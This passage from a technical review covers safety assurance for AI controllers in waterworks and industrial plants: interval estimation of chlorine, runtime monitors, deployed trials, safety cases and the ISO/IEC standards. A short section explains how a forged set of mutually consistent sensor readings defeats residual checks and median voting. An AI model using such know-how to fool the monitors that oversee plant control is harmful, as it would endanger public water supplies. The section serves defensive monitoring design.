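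An observer can recover the full state only if the measurements contain enough information about it, a property called observability. Kazma, Elsherif and Taha (2024), in *Observability and Generalized Sensor Placement for Nonlinear Quality Models*, note that people who estimate water quality typically assume observability without checking it. They also criticise the usual models, in which chlorine decays at its own rate, because chlorine in real pipes reacts with organic matter, ammonia and nitrite. They therefore choose sensor sites with a model that includes a second substance. An earlier method, from *Revisiting the Water Quality Sensor Placement Problem* (2020), picks the sites from which a Kalman filter can best estimate chlorine elsewhere in the network.

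A Kalman filter gives a most likely value, but a safety limit needs a worst case. Set-based estimation starts from limits on every error and calculates all the states that are consistent with the measurements. An interval observer does this with two sets of equations, one for the upper bound and one for the lower. For water that has spent $t$ hours in a pipe, the bounds are

$$C_{\min}\, e^{-k_{\max} t} \;\le\; C(t) \;\le\; C_{\max}\, e^{-k_{\min} t}$$

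where $C_{\min}$ and $C_{\max}$ bound the concentration at the start of the pipe, and $k_{\min}$ and $k_{\max}$ bound the decay rate.

In *An interval estimator for chlorine monitoring in drinking water distribution systems*, Łangowski and Brdys (2017) proved that their estimator's bounds always contain the true chlorine concentration if errors stay within the assumed limits. They tested it on a model of the network that serves about 40,000 people in Chojnice, Poland. With errors of about 2% in flows and chlorine readings, and with altered decay rates, the simulated concentrations always stayed within the bounds. However, the estimator has to change its equations when flows in the network change direction, and they checked only by simulation that it remains stable through these changes.

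Vrachimis, Eliades and Polycarpou (2018), in *Real-time hydraulic interval state estimation for water transport networks*, used real flow and level data from Cyprus. One tank had no meter on its outlet, so they estimated the outflow both from the sum of the flows to customers and from the tank's inflow and change in level. Over two days the estimates differed by 18.8 m³ an hour on average, which looks like a leak. But when they allowed for sensor errors of 2%, each estimate became a range, and the two ranges overlapped at nearly every moment. The utility also had no record of a leak.

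The same allowance can hide a real leak. When the researchers simulated a leak of 20 m³ an hour, the readings from a simulated pressure sensor went outside their bounds only at night, when low demand made the pressure loss easier to detect.

*Disinfection scheduling in water distribution networks considering input time-delay uncertainty* describes a controller that chooses chlorine doses directly from estimated bounds. In two simulated case studies, the controller kept chlorine above the lower limit while demand varied by up to 20% from its nominal value.

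### Pipe ends and pathogens

The bounds are least useful far from any sensor. Suppose water leaves the tank with 0.75 to 0.85 mg/L of chlorine and the decay rate is between 0.02 and 0.05 per hour. After a day in the pipes, the concentration is between 0.23 and 0.53 mg/L. After two days it is between 0.07 and 0.33 mg/L, so it could be above or below 0.2. Wang and colleagues report that chlorine is particularly hard to maintain at the far ends of networks, where the water is oldest. A larger dose at the works would help there but create more by-products, so some utilities inject smaller doses at several points along the way.

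Sensors at every junction would be too expensive. Barcelona's network has more than 4,600 km of pipes and 200 water-quality sensors and analysers, according to Garcia and colleagues, or about one for every 23 km. A guarantee about the water leaving the treatment works doesn't cover the water at every tap unless engineers also have reliable bounds on travel times and decay.

Pathogens are even harder to monitor, because laboratory tests take too long to guide a controller, so chlorine contact serves as a proxy for their absence. This proxy fails for *Cryptosporidium*, which resists even 2 to 6 mg/L of chlorine according to *Defining Established and Emerging Microbial Risks in the Aquatic Environment*. The tank could therefore meet its CT limit (chlorine concentration multiplied by contact time) all year and still deliver infectious water.

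Turbidity, or cloudiness, is another stand-in, used in place of measuring pathogens in water. In 1993 one of Milwaukee's two treatment plants failed around 23 March, and the city shut it down on 9 April. *Dose-response relationships for environmentally mediated infectious disease transmission models* reconstructs the resulting *Cryptosporidium* outbreak from daily turbidity readings and only two water samples with parasite counts. Turbidity generally correlates poorly with pathogens, but it is a better indicator when a single event, such as a failed filter, increases both. *The Elderly and Waterborne Cryptosporidium Infection* also relies on turbidity, because nobody was routinely testing Milwaukee's water for the parasite.

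Warning signs can also appear in data that no controller uses. A few weeks before an outbreak in Östersund, Sweden, weekly laboratory tests found about ten times the usual level of *E. coli* on three occasions, as *Large Outbreak of Cryptosporidium hominis Infection Transmitted through the Public Water Supply* reports.

*New Perspectives in Monitoring Drinking Water Microbial Quality* summarises an analysis of 61 outbreaks from public water supplies in the European Union. Of the parasite outbreaks with a single failure in treatment, 90% involved poor filtration. Disinfection failures contributed to 75% of the outbreaks from bacteria, viruses or a mixture of pathogens. A waterworks therefore needs a separate limit for its filters, and its guarantee should cover a named treatment rather than the safety of the water in general. Nineteen of the 61 outbreaks involved a fault in the distribution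 network, which a guarantee about treatment would not cover.

### Monitoring the assumptions

Engineers can check many assumptions while the plant runs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends monitoring whether the uncertainty limits and operating conditions that a proof assumes still hold. The simplest monitor compares a disturbance with its assumed bound. If a burst main raises demand to 0.06 m³/s, the tank needs 2.7 m of water instead of 2.25 m, and the proof, which assumes at most 0.05 m³/s, no longer applies.

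A residual is the difference between a measurement and the model's prediction. For the tank's level over $n$ minutes, it is

$$r = h_{k+n} - h_k - 0.6\sum_{i=k}^{k+n-1}(u_i - q_i)$$

The errors in two gauge readings can add up to 10 cm, so a smaller residual is not enough to tell whether anything is wrong. Suppose the tank leaks 0.002 m³/s and the flow meters are accurate to 2%. At full inflow and peak demand, the meters' combined error can reach 0.0026 m³/s, which is more than the leak. On a quiet night with the inlet closed, the meter errors vanish and the leak lowers the level by 0.12 cm a minute, so the residual exceeds 10 cm after about 84 minutes.

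Other monitors check for inputs unlike those in the design data. One such monitor compares the twin's latest forecast error with 199 past errors and raises an alarm if the latest is among the two largest of the 200. As with conformal prediction, the false-alarm rate is at most 1% if past and present days are exchangeable. One check a day would produce up to about four false alarms a year on average. Ten such monitors could produce about 37, and staff may start to ignore the alarms.

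An analyser that wrongly reads 0.8 mg/L will not trigger a monitor of this kind, because 0.8 is the most common reading. A residual check can also miss slow drift. If engineers refit the digital twin to the analyser's readings every week, the twin reproduces the drift and the residual stays small. They need an independent reference, such as laboratory samples, that the refitting does not use.

Deliberate manipulation violates the same assumption as bad calibration. A forged reading of 0.8 mg/L has the same effect on the water as a miscalibrated one, but an attacker can change several sensors at once and choose values that agree with one another. Taking the middle of three readings does not protect against this if the attacker controls two of them. A sample that staff collect and analyse by hand is harder to forge remotely.

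### After an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on what is wrong, which the alarm alone may not show. Garcia and colleagues automated the reasoning of Barcelona's water experts with two checks. A neural network predicts each sensor's next reading from its past readings, and a second model compares the sensor with one upstream. If only the first check fails, the software reports a real change in water quality, since both sensors show it. If the second check fails, the software reports a sensor fault, whether or not the first check also fails.

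This rule is dangerously wrong if sewage enters the pipe between the two sensors and uses up chlorine, because only the downstream reading falls. The software would classify that as a sensor fault and might send a technician to repair a working analyser. Operators should therefore treat such an alarm as possible contamination until a sample rules it out.

Handing control to the backup is the wrong response if the backup depends on the failed sensor. When the analyser reading and the estimate from the dose disagree, the waterworks can assume the lowest chlorine concentration consistent with either, which is 0.52 mg/L in the maintenance example. At that concentration, the tank needs about 3.46 m of water at peak demand, and filling it from 2.25 m takes about 67 minutes with the inlet fully open. Raising the chlorine dose at the same time may shorten the shortfall, but the dosing loop must first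 stop using the suspect analyser, or it will cut the dose again.

A monitor that takes a day to confirm drift cannot prevent such a shortfall by itself, so the margin has to cover any error that can build up before the alarm.

### Learning while the plant ages

Pumps wear out, valves slow down and deposits build up in pipes, so a controller that keeps learning seems to suit an old plant better than a fixed controller does. But it may have to take risks to learn. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) works out when a controller can gather enough evidence without risking a violation.

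The main example is a device with limited thermal headroom $d_t$, which must not fall below zero:

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - \theta u_t^2, \qquad y_t = \theta u_t + \text{noise}$$

A larger command $u_t$ produces more output. In a healthy device $\theta$ is zero and commands use up no headroom, while in a worn one $\theta$ is positive. The controller receives only the noisy signal $y_t$ and must stay safe with either device.

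Until it has ruled out wear, it may therefore spend only what a worn device could bear, so the sum of $u_t^2$ cannot exceed $d_0/\theta$. The commands also provide the evidence, in proportion to the same sum. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the total information available before the controller exceeds the worn device's budget is at most

$$\frac{\theta\, d_0}{2\sigma^2}$$

This ceiling does not depend on how long the controller waits. But the controller needs more evidence for longer runs if the permitted probability of a violation shrinks with run length. For a permitted probability of $1/T^2$ over $T$ steps, it needs about $2\ln T$, or 14 for a thousand steps and 28 for a million. Smaller commands do not help, because they use less headroom but also provide less evidence.

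Saligrama proves that any controller that is safe for both devices must then give up a fixed share of the extra output a healthy device could deliver. If the ceiling is 1, the share is at least 18% over a long run. A sensor that measures the remaining headroom directly can remove this tradeoff, so a plant may gain more from a temperature sensor on a pump than from a better learning algorithm.

Learning works when a safe experiment is informative and repeatable. In Saligrama's example, a vehicle with brakes of unknown strength repeatedly approaches a wall from the same distance. It starts slowly enough that even the weakest plausible brakes would stop it in time, brakes fully and measures the deceleration. Each stop is safe and improves the estimate of brake strength, so the vehicle can start faster next time, and its average shortfall from the best safe speed tends to zero.

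The storage tank allows a similar test. Its backup works only if the inlet can deliver more than the peak demand of 0.05 m³/s. To check this, staff can run the inlet at full flow for 20 minutes every week, starting from a level of 2.6 m, which raises the level to at most 3.56 m. If the meters record demand accurately, staff can calculate the inlet's capacity from the change in level to within about 0.008 m³/s.

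The theorem for repeatable experiments also requires the unknown quantity to stay fixed. Brakes violate this condition because they weaken with wear, so old measurements make them look stronger than they are. On an ageing plant, engineers have to discard old data or assume a maximum rate of wear, and some uncertainty always remains.

### When to repeat the verification

The implication that turns an abstract guarantee into an operational one also helps engineers decide what work to repeat after a change. A proof covers a particular model and design, including the trained network if the proof is about the network. If either changes, engineers need a new proof. If the plant or its surroundings change, they first check whether the old assumptions still hold. If one has failed, they must correct the model and prove the result again.

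| Change at the waterworks | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain a network that has its own proof | The proof for the new network |
| Developers retrain a network behind a verified filter or backup | The statistical evidence about the network, but not the filter's or backup's proof |
| Engineers refit the model inside the filter | The filter's proof and its error bounds |
| Staff replace the chlorine analyser | The check of its error against laboratory samples |
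| The inlet valve now takes 180 s to respond instead of 120 s | The switching thresholds, which move to 3.758 m and 2.42 m |
| An internal wall of the tank collapses | The baffling factor, the minimum level and everything derived from them |

A controller that learns continuously changes its network at every update, so a proof about the network goes out of date almost immediately. A fixed filter or backup avoids this problem, as long as its own model is checked again whenever it learns from the same data. Staff also have to restart their count of demands on the tank's trip after any retraining.

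## How AI controllers in real facilities are guarded

In the best-documented cases, companies guard an AI controller with the conventional controls, interlocks and operators the plant already had. None of their reports contains a proof that the plant stays within its limits. The cases differ in how much the AI is allowed to change, from a few temperature setpoints to every chemical dose in a waterworks, and in how much the companies have published.

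### Setpoints above an existing controller

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two three-month trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane. The AI ran the cooling plant of a university campus in one trial and of a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic in the other. It alternated days with Trane's rule-based controller, so it ran each plant for about 45 days.

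The AI acted directly, but only through setpoints and on/off decisions. It chose 12 quantities, including water temperatures, flows and the number of pumps in use. Every five minutes, the software took these steps:

1. List up to 100,000 combinations of commands that satisfy all 59 limits on the commands themselves.
2. For each combination, let ten neural networks predict the energy use and 24 limited quantities, such as the highest water temperature in the next 15 minutes.
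3. Discard every combination for which the average prediction plus one standard deviation of the ten predictions exceeds a limit.
4. Send the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5% of cases, try a promising but less certain one instead.

The first step guarantees that commands stay within their limits, provided the engineers wrote those limits correctly. The limits on temperatures and flows hold only if the predictions are right. Even if the prediction errors followed a normal distribution with the standard deviation in step 3, a command at the edge of the permitted range would break a temperature or flow limit about one time in six. The ten networks were also trained on the same data, so they can agree and all be wrong. Luo and colleagues accepted small violations of the temperature and flow limits, which is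 reasonable when the result is a building that gets slightly too warm.

The building management system checked each command and could alter it before it reached the equipment. Control returned automatically to Trane's rules if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted command. Either company could also switch the AI off, and Trane had to switch it back on by hand. Unlike a Simplex module, the tolerance rule responds only after a violation, so in the storage tank such a rule would let some under-treated water through.

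The AI used 9% less energy than Trane's rules at the university and 13% less at the other site. It saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment runs close to its maximum and the AI has fewer choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

The trials also revealed a problem with learning from normal operation. Trane's rules had almost always used nearly the same settings, so the first networks could predict the plant's behavior well even if their predictions did not depend on the commands. A safety check that relied on such a network would rate a harmful command the same as a harmless one. The engineers found the fault by changing one command at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. They then restricted the networks' inputs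 and trained the networks only on data from when the AI ran the plant, because its settings varied more.

The networks also predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which was not far enough for some decisions. A chiller may switch on or off only once in two hours, so the engineers used hand-written rules to set the number of running chillers.

In one case the AI learned to compensate for a sensor error. The chilled water was supposed to be no warmer than 45 °F (7.2 °C) at the main sensor, but one chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main one. The AI set that chiller to 47 °F, which produced 45 °F at the main sensor. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the data would have looked the same, so the AI would have made the same correction. The water would then have been too warm, and every check would still have passed.

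The method grew out of earlier work on Google's data centres. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) reports that software there collects data from thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts the effect of possible cooling actions and picks the most efficient one within safety limits. The economics survey's author doubts that this counts as reinforcement learning, having found no public primary source that settled the question. But Luo and colleagues, who include Google staff, say their own reinforcement learning algorithm is similar to the one in the data centres.

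### Direct control of a distillation column

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, the AI controls less equipment but has more authority over it. It moves two valves on a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to set these valves by hand because conventional automation had failed to control them well. Yokogawa (2022), the automation company that supplied the AI, reports that the AI first ran the column for 35 days, when the chemical company JSR owned the plant. The present owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the AI after a further run brought the test to almost a year, according to Yokogawa (2023).

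The companies gave the AI control in stages. It learned on a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then compared its commands with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and with live data. For a time, operators typed the AI's proposed valve positions into the control system. The AI moved the valves directly only after that.

Throughout the trial, the plant kept its existing interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment, and staff had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant employees say they can simply stop the AI and return to normal operation. But before the AI, operators controlled these two valves manually, so the fallback depends on them keeping up a skill they no longer practise every day.

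Another weakness of human override was that some operators were unsure when to use it. During the 35 days, several phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they would not have considered. An operator who cannot tell an unusual but good command from a bad one may stop the AI needlessly or wait too long, and one who feels obliged to ask first loses time.

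The AI used 40% less steam than manual control and kept the liquid level within 5% of its target, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa reports that "no problems were observed", and an employee rated the AI 100% reliable. However, 35 days without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one every 12 days, at 95% confidence (the 3/n rule). Even after a full year without one, the true rate could be as high as three failures a year. The interlocks therefore remain the main reason to consider the column safe.

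It is also unclear whether a single controller ran for the whole year. The 2023 announcement describes the same AI model staying in use after maintenance changed the plant, and cites this as a sign of robustness. The later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. These may be different shutdowns. If they are the same one, the first 35 days are not evidence about the version that ran for the rest of the year.

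### Waterworks and wastewater plants

The AI with the widest authority runs drinking-water plants in South Korea. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes the system, which the state water company K-water has built for its 43 large plants. Its models analyse the data every one to five minutes and directly control inlet valves and the doses of chlorine, ozone and coagulant (a chemical that makes particles clump together and settle). K-water completed its pilot at the Hwaseong plant in April 2022, according to its *AI Water Treatment Plant*. The plant treats up to 260,000 m³ a day and has 25 employees, but people have little part in setting the doses, according to a summary by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government.

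Speed is a good safety argument for such a system. Shin reports that operators who rely on laboratory tests take more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the river, while the AI responds to sensor data at once. The software sorts the incoming water into ten types and has separate models for normal water, heavy rain, high turbidity and algae.

But the models learn from only one to three years of data. A flood that comes once every five years on average has a 55% chance of being absent from a three-year record. The models have the least data on crises, so that is when a waterworks most needs a fallback that does not depend on them. Yet *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a page from the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, praises the system because it "eliminates reliance on manual intervention during crises".

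Shin does not describe a limit enforced outside the AI or a fallback controller. The plants may well have both, but without a description, nobody outside K-water can judge whether a trip would stop the water if the AI added too little chlorine. The AI sets the chlorine dose using residual chlorine readings, so a badly calibrated analyser could also cause it to add the wrong amount.

The published results are mostly about cost. Shin reports a 4% reduction in chemicals for the early development work at Hwaseong, while the Blue Dot page reports 14% for the plant and 10% less electricity. Shin lists savings of about $6.8 million a year as an achievement, but the Blue Dot page gives almost the same sum, 9.5 billion won, as a projection for all 43 plants, so Shin's figure may be a forecast. Neither source reports how often the treated water missed a limit.

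A smaller Korean trial tested each of the AI's coagulant doses on a digital twin before it went to the plant. Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* reports that the Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology announced the system in December 2025. Seven models predict the best dose every hour. In a 12-week official test, the plant used 6.88% less coagulant, and turbidity stayed at or below 1 NTU (the standard unit of cloudiness). Even after 12 weeks without trouble, trouble could still occur on up to 3.5% of days, or about 13 days a year, and 12 weeks cannot cover every season.

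Other utilities have moved in the same direction, with less published detail:

- Daejeon's Wolpyeong drinking-water plant was due to begin full operation of automatic AI dosing of coagulant in May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*.
- With Seoul's wastewater operator, Yeo, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Autonomous control and verification of wastewater treatment*, describe software that predicts the quality of the outgoing water from a biological model and AI, then adjusts air flow and recirculation automatically.
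- The company SK ecoplant announced in August 2024 that its AI would stop merely suggesting actions at wastewater plants and carry them out without an operator, as Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"* reports.

### Systems that only advise

In Japan, the government institute NILIM has set out a more cautious role for AI in wastewater treatment. Its *Guideline for introducing advanced assistive technology* (2025) covers software that shows staff a recommended action and the reason for it, after which the staff decide. By 2018, the number of municipal sewerage employees had fallen to 60% of its 1997 peak, and NILIM wants the software to pass on the knowledge of experienced operators who retire. But advisory software is safe only as long as somebody can recognise bad advice, and a new employee who learned the job from the software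 is less able to do this than the expert whose decisions trained it.

*Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (Scaramuzza and Tamburri, 2026) studies another advisory system, for a remotely operated vehicle that buries power cables in the seabed. Water jets loosen the soil, and a guide 15 m behind them pushes the cable down. At a typical 250 m an hour, the guide reaches the loosened soil 3.6 minutes later, which gives the software time to predict a harmful load on the guide. The dashboard that engineers use can lag by 15 minutes, longer than the time available, but the model is small enough to run on a 32 kB chip on the vehicle.

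The protection is outside the model. If the force on the cable exceeds a safety limit, the guide retracts. This prevents damage but may leave the cable too shallow, and the crew then has to make an expensive second pass. Like the storage tank's trip at 1 m, the limit protects equipment but doesn't ensure the required result.

The model is useful as a warning but too inaccurate to replace that limit. Given a moment before a harmful peak and an ordinary moment, it assigns the higher risk to the first 84% of the time. Scaramuzza and Tamburri estimate, from replaying records of past projects, that its advice would cut lost time by 11%. They call the estimate indicative and recommend a controlled field trial.

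Their analysis also shows that records of careful operation can make a dangerous action look safe. Experts expected higher speed to cause load peaks, but the records from 42 cables showed no consistent effect. The researchers suspect that crews speed up only where the soil is easy. If an AI controller learned from these records that speed is harmless, it might speed up in difficult soil too.

### Comparison of authority and evidence

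| Facility | What the AI may do | Limits outside the AI | Fallback | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two building complexes | Choose 12 setpoints and equipment settings every 5 minutes | Checks in the building management system | Rule-based controller, automatically or by hand | Two 3-month comparisons: 9% and 13% less energy |
| Yokkaichi column | Move two valves directly | Interlocks and emergency shutdown | Operators stop the AI and take over | 35 days, then almost a year in total: 40% less steam, no problems reported |
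| K-water's plants | Set valves and chemical doses, with new analysis every 1–5 minutes | Not described | Not described | Savings in cost, chemicals and electricity |
| Korean coagulant trial | Set one dose every hour | Test on a digital twin | Not described | 12 weeks: 6.88% less coagulant, turbidity at most 1 NTU |
| Cable-burying vehicle | Advise the operator up to 3 minutes ahead | Guide retracts at a force limit | The operator remains in control | Replay of records: estimated 11% less lost time |

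The building trials come closest to proving safety, because the software can send only commands that satisfy the 59 written limits. This doesn't guarantee the resulting temperatures. The buildings, the column and the vehicle all rely on conventional protection against risks that their software doesn't rule out. For K-water's plants and the coagulant trial, the only public evidence of safety is good results and no reported failures.

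### Limits exceeded without an attacker

Luo and colleagues describe an AI controller that sometimes exceeded its limits even though nobody had attacked it. It kept sensor readings within the limits most of the time, about as often as Trane's rules did. Control of the plant was sometimes taken from the AI automatically, which led the engineers to discover faults in the data. The report mentions no harm to people or equipment.

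The data from the two sites contained readings from stuck sensors, sudden jumps, and readings in different units from the limits. A wrong unit can disable a check completely. If a limit of 45 °F is entered as 45 and the sensor reports in Celsius, the check accepts water at up to 113 °F.

Some of the limits turned out to be too tight, since Trane's rules also broke them, so the companies relaxed them. This is sensible for comfort limits written down for the first time, but it could be a serious mistake at a waterworks. If both the old controller and the AI let the storage tank fall below 2.25 m at peak demand, both are sending out under-treated water, and relaxing the limit would only hide the problem.

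Conventional automation has done far worse, as when it overfilled the reservoir at Taum Sauk. Neither Yokogawa nor K-water reports a comparable accident with AI, but this is weak evidence of safety. Both have an interest in the technology's success, and a company that ends a trial after a bad week has little reason to announce it. Good protection also conceals the AI's errors. If an interlock blocks a dangerous command, the product may still be fine, and the plant's log may record only that the interlock worked.

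Operators could provide much stronger evidence. K-water's 43 plants together run for about 377,000 hours a year. One year without a dangerous failure at any of them would be long enough to support a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, if the plants are similar and independent enough for their records to be pooled. K-water would have to publish every missed limit, every trip and every time staff took over, along with the software version in use.

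## Safety cases, standards and certification

Even complete operating records, together with proofs and test results, are not a guarantee until someone shows how they support a claim about the water. Engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks one claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so assessors can challenge any step separately.

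### A safety case for the storage tank

For the waterworks' storage tank, the top claim could be that all water leaving the tank has had a CT (chlorine concentration multiplied by contact time) of at least 30 mg·min/L. The claim needs two conditions: demand is at most 0.05 m³/s, and the middle reading of three chlorine analysers is at least 0.8 mg/L. Four smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
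|---|---|---|
| Limits: a level of 2.40 m is enough for the required CT | The CT calculation, a tracer test of how water moves through the tank, inspections of the internal walls | A wall collapses between inspections |
| Runtime protection: the level never falls below 2.40 m | The proof of the switching rule, timed tests of the inlet valve, records of takeovers by the backup controller | The valve takes longer than 120 s to respond |
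| Sensing: the chlorine reading is accurate to 0.05 mg/L and the level gauge to 0.05 m | Weekly laboratory samples, comparison with a second gauge | A change in acidity distorts all three analysers |
| Change control: after every change, staff repeat the evidence that it affects | Version records, a list of what to repeat after each kind of change | A technician alters a calibration factor without recording it |

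The claims depend on one another. The possible error of 0.05 mg/L in the chlorine reading raises the minimum level from 2.25 m to 2.40 m. Gauge error and delays add another 14 cm, so the decision module has to hand control to the backup at a reading of 2.54 m. If laboratory samples later show errors of 0.1 mg/L, the waterworks has to raise both levels by 17 cm.

An assessor can also add up the doubts. If claim $i$ is false with probability $p_i$, and the four claims together imply the top claim, then

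$$\Pr[\text{top claim is false}] \le p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4$$

With a 1% doubt about each, the doubt about the water can be as high as 4%, whether or not the faults have a common cause.

Writing the argument down can expose missing protection. Suppose tests show that the backup takes over at most ten times a year and fails in at most 1% of takeovers. If it fails when the tank is too full, the independent trip still prevents nearly every overflow. But if it fails when the water is too low, the low-level trip at 1 m acts too late to keep under-treated water from reaching the town. If all ten takeovers were for low water, this could happen once every ten years on average.

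A valve that stops delivery when CT is too low, and fails on at most 0.5% of demands, would reduce this to once in 2,000 years. But the safety case would then also need a claim about an alternative supply.

### Evidence about the network: AMLAS

How often the backup takes over depends on the AI controller, so the safety case also needs evidence about the trained network. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published a method for this in 2021, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS). It has six stages, each of which produces evidence and a piece of the argument. Applied to the tank, they could look like this:

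1. Scope: state what the plant needs from the network, for example that the backup takes over at most ten times a year.
2. Requirements: turn this into properties that developers can test, such as opening the inlet soon enough after a jump in demand.
3. Data: show that the training and test data cover the conditions that matter, including floods, summer peaks and large fires.
4. Learning: record how the developers trained the network and why they chose its design.
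5. Verification: test the network on data that the developers did not use, or prove properties of it.
6. Deployment: test the network within the real control system, and keep checking the assumptions.

If a stage fails, the developers return to an earlier one. The York researchers mainly had in mind networks that learn from labelled examples before installation. A controller trained by reinforcement learning creates its own data in a simulator, so the third stage would also have to examine the simulator.

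The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, sets out ten "pillars" for a safety case, which extend beyond the network to areas such as hazard analysis, security, human factors and maintenance. The guide acknowledges that there is no agreed good practice yet for AI in safety systems. Developers therefore cannot simply show that they followed a standard, and need what it calls alternative safety arguments. The guide recommends caution where the consequences could be severe and much is uncertain.

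### Confirmation bias

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety researcher Nancy Leveson argues that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. A well-known example is the safety case for the British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise.

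The tank's safety case could go wrong in the same way. A company that has already paid for an AI controller wants to switch it on, so its engineers may present 300 successful takeovers as strong evidence without mentioning that none happened during a flood.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the fault lies in how people write and review them. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and focusing them on the main risks. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby ask engineers to search for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each one. The last column of the tank's table starts a list of defeaters. Fixed standards have the same problem, since people can also collect paperwork to show compliance. The defenders' reply is convincing only if someone who gains nothing from approving the controller looks for the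 defeaters.

### TR 5469 and the role of the AI

Safety standards have traditionally kept AI out of safety functions. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above. The reasons include doubts about whether engineers can predict, understand and test its behaviour. The entry in the standard's tables is headed "artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it may not cover every use of AI. If it does, a neural network should not decide when the tank's overflow trip acts, because the trip has to meet SIL 2.

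In January 2024, the standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on the subject, TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it. The report covers three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a network that decides when the trip closes the inlet.
- Conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, such as the float switch and valve that limit what the tank's AI controller can do.
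- AI as a tool for designing safety functions, such as a language model that drafts the trip's logic.

A more detailed scale shows how close the AI is to the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network that triggers the trip |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no such decisions | A network that looks for faults in the float switch |
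| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes the trip's logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests tests for the trip |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The AI controller |
| D | Outside the safety function, and cannot affect it | Software that forecasts the electricity bill |

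TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology entirely with existing safety standards. For class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, but known additional methods can cover the rest. For class III, no sufficient methods are known. Deep-learning models are usually in class II or III, although the ordinary software libraries they run on can be in class I.

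At levels A to C, a class II network must meet additional requirements and may learn only before installation, while class III technology has no recognised route to approval. At level D, engineers can use existing safety methods with technology of any class, and the AI may keep learning while it runs.

The tank's AI controller belongs at level C, because the report's example of that level is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. A controller that keeps learning in operation therefore does not fit the scheme, and neither does a language model that chooses the inflow if an assessor puts the model in class III.

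This gives developers a reason to claim level D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) claims level D for software that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows operators the result. A separate, conventional system carries out any emergency shutdown. The separation is good design, but operators who trust a wrong prediction may respond too late and leave more leaks for the shutdown system to handle. Such an indirect effect points to level C.

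KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, criticised the approach in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* (2022) because the usage level does not take into account how dangerous the plant is. A network that controls an ornamental fountain could therefore get the same level as one that controls a chlorine store. KAN also reported disagreement about the technology classes, which depend only on whether safety standards cover a technology, although those standards had hardly addressed AI.

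### The status of TS 22440

TR 5469 is a technical report, which describes methods but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a controller against it. ISO and IEC are therefore developing a technical specification, TS 22440, in three parts. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, part 1 sets requirements for use with existing functional safety standards, so it would supplement IEC 61508. Part 2 contains guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and part 3 gives examples. All three parts cover the same three uses of AI as TR 5469.

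BSI reports that a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1 entered the work programme in May 2024. Part 3 was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, the latest step in its project entry. The committee still had to deal with the comments and approve a final text, so a supplier that advertised "compliance with TS 22440" based on such a draft would be citing a text that could still change.

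### Aviation, road vehicles and machinery

Other industries are also writing rules for learned components, and they ask for different evidence:

| Field | Document | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Proposed AI rules of EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency | Consultation opened in November 2025 | Defined operating conditions, representative data, tested performance, explanations for users |
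| Aviation | SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Still a draft at the end of 2025 | Records of every development stage, from requirements and data to the installed network |
| Road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | A safety argument, requirements for data, tests, monitoring after sale |
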